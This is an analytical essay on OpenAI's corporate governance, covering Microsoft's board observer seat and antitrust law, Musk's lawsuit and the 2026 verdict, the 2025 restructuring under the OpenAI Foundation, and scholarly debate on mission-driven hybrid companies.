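Microsoft had neither a board seat nor an observer when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, but its job offers probably did more to reverse his removal than a board seat could have done to prevent it. Packin and Alon-Beck describe this kind of influence without a vote, although Microsoft's did not come from an observer.

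The CMA's findings also suggest that most of Microsoft's influence came from sources other than the observer seat, which let it hear the directors' discussions. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. The CMA examined several possible sources of that influence: Microsoft's investment and involvement in governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. *Open and shut*, an analysis of the decision by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the companies' internal documents showed Microsoft dealing regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and using its position as largest investor to shape commercial policy. In March 2025, eight months after the observer had left, the CMA still found "a high level of material influence", though not control.

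### Whether the seat kept Microsoft within antitrust law

In their post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Packin and Alon-Beck call Microsoft's observer seat a strategic move that gave the company insight into OpenAI's governance while staying within limits that a directorship might have exceeded. They present it as an example of how companies can work together while complying with antitrust law.

The wording of Section 8 offers some support, since it covers a "director or officer" and an observer is neither. Section 8 also applies only to companies that compete, above certain levels of sales. Microsoft and OpenAI probably met that condition. The CMA found that both developed AI models and supplied services such as chatbots, and Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report a few weeks after giving up the seat.

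In August 2023, three months before Microsoft got its seat, three members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in a case about energy companies that even an observer at a rival could give competitors access to each other's secrets and influence over each other's decisions. That December, the FTC and the Justice Department raised similar concerns in their merger guidelines about minority investors with observer rights.

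The two agencies went further in January 2025. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, they argued that nobody can escape Section 8 by serving as an "observer" on a competitor's board, because courts look at what a person does there and not at the title. They qualified this by saying an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", and they took no position on the facts of Microsoft's case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which the FTC's other Republican member joined, objected only to a separate argument about unfair competition. Ferguson became FTC chairman later that month, so the agencies' view was likely to outlast the Biden administration. By November, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board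 Interlock Review* (2025) was advising companies to prepare for closer scrutiny of shared directors.

The filing was only an argument to a court. Musk had asked for an order against overlapping board roles at the two companies, citing both Templeton's seat and Hoffman's earlier service. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused this and his other requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A refusal at that stage means the plaintiff has not justified early relief. It does not make the arrangement lawful, and the trial did not settle whether it was. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict.

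Packin and Alon-Beck wrote their posts before the 2025 filing, but the warnings of 2023 were public, so "complying" was too confident a word. An observer seat carried less antitrust risk than a directorship but did not eliminate it.

### Microsoft's departure

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, nine days after OpenAI announced the seat. Its main question was whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI by helping to bring Altman back. The FTC was also examining the partnership, and in June 2024 European Union officials said they would look at it again.

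Microsoft gave up its observer seat on 9 July 2024. In its letter to OpenAI, Microsoft said an observer was no longer necessary because of the new board's "significant progress" (Chan, 2024, *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*). Apple, which was about to build ChatGPT into its phones, dropped plans for a role of its own (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*).

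Packin and Alon-Beck state as fact in their abstract that regulatory scrutiny led Microsoft to leave. That is a reasonable inference, and Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer Chan interviewed, also drew it. But Microsoft never gave that reason, and it had others. In *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing*, Meyer (2024) pointed to the awkwardness of having two competing customers at board meetings, and quoted a retired board chairman who doubted that directors could speak candidly in front of customers or large shareholders. Packin and Alon-Beck raise the same concern, writing that observers may have a "chilling effect" on directors.

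### The Inflection problem and the proposed reforms

Packin and Alon-Beck saw benefits in the observer role, but they worried that Microsoft's observer could pass information from OpenAI's meetings to a company that now employed a rival team. In March 2024 Microsoft had acquired some assets of Inflection AI, a smaller developer of AI models, and hired Mustafa Suleyman and much of his team. (Packin and Alon-Beck's post calls Suleyman Inflection's chief scientist, but he was its chief executive.)

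There is no public evidence that Templeton did this, and Microsoft already had a great deal of technical information because it held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. The board's plans were more sensitive, since directors might discuss fundraising, deals with Microsoft's competitors, or how to negotiate with Microsoft itself. A contract could require an observer to leave for such discussions, but the company would have to anticipate the conflict. An observer's resignation does not undo the harm either, because the investor keeps what it has learned. The Justice Department and the FTC used that argument in 2025 to explain why a Section 8 claim can continue after a board role ends.

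The article's abstract calls for further work to define what observers should disclose, when they should be liable and to whom they should be accountable. For Microsoft's seat, a disclosure rule might have required OpenAI to publish the contract's terms, including when the observer had to leave the room. A liability rule might have given Templeton a legal duty of confidentiality to OpenAI that did not depend on the contract.

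Investors choose the observer role partly because it carries so few duties. If observers faced the same liability as directors, investors might prefer less formal channels, such as the regular meetings for partners and investors that replaced observer seats at OpenAI in 2024. Such meetings keep investors out of the directors' private discussions, but they make it even harder for outsiders to find out what investors learn. Disclosure rules would therefore need to cover investors' access to a company's confidential plans, whether or not they attend board meetings.

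### An observer from the charity

In 2026 OpenAI used a non-voting observer for nearly the opposite purpose. Its nonprofit parent, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board and to the committee that oversees safety across the group. It announced that he would also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that now runs the business. Until 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

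Microsoft's observer represented an investor with no formal power over the board, while Christiano represents the charity that controls the company. As a director of the charity, he owes it a fiduciary duty and has a vote on its board. He can take what he learns at the company's meetings to a body that can act on it.

This could help the charity's directors learn more about the business, but only to a limited extent, because an observer hears what the company's directors hear. Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the board itself.

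Christiano has a second employer with an interest in OpenAI. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself in that job from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which covers OpenAI's competitors' models too.

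## Whether a nonprofit can control a company with private investors

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 but left the charity in control. Christiano observes the board of the company that took its present form then. Ten months before the reorganisation, Alon-Beck had written about whether an organisation like OpenAI can serve a mission and investors at once.

### Serving two masters

She made the argument with Seth Oranburg, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, in *Musk's OpenAI and Warren Clashes to Steer AI Governance's Future* (Bloomberg Law, 27 December 2024). They discuss Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Senator Elizabeth Warren's concern that Musk would have conflicts of interest as a government adviser, but not Altman's firing. Any lesson for November 2023 is therefore an inference from their general argument.

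Alon-Beck and Oranburg treat OpenAI as a hybrid that combines a public mission with private investors, and ask whether it can serve "two masters" without sacrificing one to the other. They argue that no one has worked out how to do this in practice, because one goal often displaces the other, and that current law was not designed for hybrids. The public benefit corporation (PBC) comes closest, since its directors must consider society as well as shareholders, but PBC law does not provide for capped returns like OpenAI's. They want policymakers to adapt the PBC or create a separate framework, and suggest that capped profit might one day become a standard form.

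They also want hybrids to be open about their goals and structure, and to have strong, independent boards that put the mission first. They write that directors who gain financially from the business are "in a biased position" when making decisions about the mission.

Nonprofits do control some successful companies with outside investors. Two Harvard scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), describe two examples in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. A trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both charities need the company's profits to do their work, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. But OpenAI's charity may have to stop the company from selling a profitable product because it is dangerous. Alon-Beck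 and Oranburg's pessimism is therefore better founded for a mission like OpenAI's than for hybrids in general.

None of the three outside directors who voted to fire Altman held a stake in the business, so they passed the article's test for bias. But their independence gave them no way to hold out against the staff and investors, and they lost within five days. The article's call for transparency fits the case better, since the directors said almost nothing and might have won more support by saying more.

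### Musk's lawsuit

Alon-Beck first commented on Musk's case in March 2024, the day after he filed it in California. She told VentureBeat that Musk was entitled to sue, but that founding a rival company, xAI, had given him "incentives to sabotage" OpenAI, and she expected any judge to notice this. She also said that Delaware law should govern the dispute because OpenAI had formed all its entities there. Musk, she suggested, might have filed in California hoping for a better result after rulings against him in Delaware. She thought the two states could compete over the case, which might take it to the Supreme Court.

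Alon-Beck had good grounds for applying Delaware law to the directors' duties, because American courts, wherever they sit, generally apply the law of the state where a corporation was formed to its internal affairs. But California also had a say when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The attorneys general of both states reviewed the plans in parallel and set similar conditions.

Musk dropped the first suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. His claims came to include antitrust violations, fraud and racketeering. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent only some of them to trial in April 2026. Local News Matters (2026) reported that she put those first because she saw a public interest in resolving them quickly. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al* lists the claims sent to trial as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and puts Musk's donations to OpenAI at $38 million.

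"It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk said, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk "didn't get his way" and had wanted to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to The Next Web's *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way.”* Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI also argued online that its mission had never changed and that it had refused to let any individual have "absolute control".

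Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the sum at stake at $150 billion. Musk promised to give any award to OpenAI's nonprofit, which answered the suspicion that he was after money. It did not answer Alon-Beck's point about sabotage, because he also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the for-profit business, and either would have helped xAI.

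The jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Its finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Fortune that day that the judge had said she would have dismissed the case herself. He mentioned a possible appeal, but no appeal ruling is known. Musk's motives did not decide the case, and the verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

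Alon-Beck gave at least two interviews about the trial. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses Elon Musk’s trial against OpenAI* (2026) summarises her comments to *The Dispatch* on Musk's allegations and demands, and on OpenAI's reply that he had also pushed for control. After the verdict she spoke on the radio programme *America At Night*. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI trial* (2026) lists the topics as corporate governance, technology litigation and accountability in AI. Neither notice includes a quotation from her or her view on which side was right.

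Musk faced an obstacle besides the deadline. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course. That job falls mainly to state attorneys general, and those of Delaware and California had set their terms for OpenAI six months before the trial.

### The October 2025 restructuring

On the day Alon-Beck and Oranburg's article appeared, OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a PBC. Under the plan, the charity would have become a large shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the profit cap. In May 2025, after public criticism and talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI said the charity would stay in control.

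Even as a PBC's controlling shareholder, the charity could have much less power than it had before. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A PBC's directors must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general, pointed out that replacing directors would not solve this, because the new ones would have the same duty. The signatories asked for a company charter that put the mission first, and for the charity to have the power to fire the company's directors and executives.

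They got part of what they wanted. The charter of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security matters and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, directors balance the mission against those interests. For example, if the board is considering a three-month delay to a new model because it could help someone build a weapon, the directors may not count the lost revenue. They may count it, and decide either way, if the purpose of the delay is to prepare a cheaper version for poor countries.

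The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. It can veto some major transactions and any changes to the company's stated public benefit. Its safety committee can halt a model's release even when the model falls within the company's risk limits.

At the restructuring the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. If votes were proportional to shareholdings, Microsoft had more than a third of the outside votes, so the other shareholders could not remove a director without Microsoft's support.

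The table compares these terms with what Alon-Beck and Oranburg asked for. There is no evidence that OpenAI or the attorneys general were responding to their article.

| What the article asked for | OpenAI's terms from October 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The mission remains the priority | The mission alone governs safety and security; directors balance it with other interests elsewhere | Partly |
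| A strong, independent board | Most company directors must be independent of management, but nearly all the charity's directors also joined the company's board | Partly |
| Directors without a financial bias | Independent directors may have no interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who qualifies | Partly |
| Transparency | The conditions set by the attorneys general are public, but the safety committee's full powers are not | Partly |
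| PBC rules adapted to hybrids | A special charter and conditions for one company, with no general law | For OpenAI only |
| Capped profit as a possible standard form | OpenAI removed the caps | No |

The overlap between the boards is the weakest point in the nonprofit's control. All but one of the Foundation's directors at the time also joined the company's board, so the charity could offer little independent judgment. However, the attorneys general required the safety committee's chair to stay off the company's board.

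The Foundation also has a financial interest. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the latest valuation, before allowing for shares issued since. Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation's directors can spend the proceeds on causes they favour, which gives them a reason to protect profits even if they own no shares. Alon-Beck and Oranburg warn of bias only in directors who gain personally.

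While the company is private, only shareholders who own at least 2% of it can sue over how its directors strike the balance, and a 2% stake now costs about $25 billion.

### Directors whom investors cannot remove

The company's directors could legally fire Altman again, and investors could not vote them out. Fried and Reiter consider this dangerous. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that such guardians can harm investors while defeating their own mission.

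Their first example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought sales there conflicted with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

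OpenAI is their second example. They say the directors who fired Altman nearly wiped out the investors. They also say the firing may have left the company less safe, because Altman returned while most of the directors left, followed later by Murati and Sutskever.

The harm to investors did not last, since the share sale closed at the price agreed before the firing. The harm to the mission is harder to assess. Fried and Reiter assume that the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, though Toner denied this and the WilmerHale review contradicted it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives and say the outcome was the same either way. That is partly right, because directors who wanted a chief executive they could trust still ended up with Altman. But Murati and Sutskever left months later, and Fried and Reiter say only that the firing may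 have caused or hastened their departures.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement. As they described it in May 2026, a trust appoints most of the company's directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without its consent. They call this a "kill switch" and concede that it makes the guardians less able to protect the public.

Alon-Beck and Oranburg could hardly accept this remedy, because they want independent boards so that investors do not decide how much the mission matters. They could answer that the directors of 2023 failed because they prepared poorly and stayed silent, and that openness might have fixed this. Fried and Reiter could still fairly reply that investors had no way to make those directors behave better. The attorneys general had some power to do so, but they are unlikely to intervene within a weekend.

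### Power that a vote does not give

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will do too much. Weiss doubts that guardians can do enough, because people who control a startup on paper often depend on others for money, computing power or talent. He adds that outsiders may know too little about the technology to judge its risks.

He illustrates the first point with a company controlled by a director who cares only about society's welfare. A safety feature would add 10 to a product's value to society, but an investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately without it. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the director gives in, because bankruptcy is worth 0, and society loses the additional 10. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, the director lets the company fail, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature.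 The threat is harmless only when the product would be too dangerous to release even with the feature.

This helps explain why the directors who fired Altman could reverse themselves without changing their minds about him. They might have thought OpenAI was better off without Altman but still preferred OpenAI with him to OpenAI without its employees. Weiss says that only "fundamentalists" on safety could completely resist this kind of pressure, and he thinks they would serve society badly. Toner's remark that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission comes close to that position, but the board did not act on it.

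Alon-Beck has little reason to disagree with Weiss about leverage, since her work with Packin on board observers also describes investors who influence companies without a vote. But this point exposes a gap in her article with Oranburg, because an independent director has no more money or computing power than any other director.

They disagree more clearly about profit caps. Weiss argues that caps do little to restrain technology companies that invest to get early access to a product or to sell cloud computing, and he cites Alon-Beck's earlier work on such investors. He adds that investors whose profits are capped may become more cautious about money and less willing to give up profit now for a safer product that might earn more later. Caps could still send money to the charity, so neither argument rules them out, but both weaken the case for making them standard.

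Gadinis draws a similar lesson from November 2023. "The capital won," he wrote in Fortune, and he expects no corporate form to prevent that. He wants courts to check whether an AI company sets its safety policies through a documented process with expert advice, makes named officers responsible for them, and reports the results to an independent board committee. This would make Alon-Beck and Oranburg's call for transparency more concrete, although a company could follow every step and still make a reckless decision.

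### Whether the law had already chosen a master

The charity law specialists Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz instead treat the nonprofit as central. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a March 2024 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they wrote that coverage of Altman's removal had focused "on the wrong actor". If the nonprofit is central, the main legal question about November 2023 is whether the directors served the charity's purpose, and whether they treated Altman or Microsoft fairly matters much less.

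This challenges the idea that OpenAI had two masters. In 2023 the directors' legal duties and the subsidiary's operating agreement both clearly put the charity's purpose first, and OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Alon-Beck and Oranburg are right that no standard legal form existed for this arrangement, but OpenAI had built it from existing law. Their stronger reply is that, in practice, investors and employees behaved as though they had a claim on the company's future, and the directors gave way to them.

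The image of two masters fits the present company better, since its directors must weigh profit against the mission on everything except safety and security. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, that this is the wrong use of a public benefit corporation. Legislators designed the form for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and it protects directors who give up some profit to pursue one. OpenAI started with the mission and added profit, so the same rules protect directors who move away from the mission. They also shield directors from damages for many such decisions, and there is no clear standard for judging whether the directors struck the right balance.

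Fried and Reiter worry that the same freedom could hurt the investors. Both fears are reasonable, because directors who must balance two sides without fixed weights can neglect either one. The charter's safety clause weakens Goldblatt's objection, but only for decisions that somebody recognises as being about safety.

Alon-Beck and Oranburg called the PBC only a "potential" blueprint and wanted lawmakers to adapt it, so they could accept much of this criticism. But Goldblatt also argues that even stricter PBC rules would miss the worst risks, such as steady commercial pressure that never forces a formal decision. He compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to demands from the US Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic resisted, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders, although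 a comparison of two companies cannot rule out other causes.

Goldblatt thinks a good structure can make failure visible and damaging enough for outsiders to respond. He treats the restructuring as the end of a two-year crisis, which would have begun around the time of the firing. The directors' vote in November 2023 made a private conflict public, but outsiders had little to respond to because the directors did not explain their reasons.
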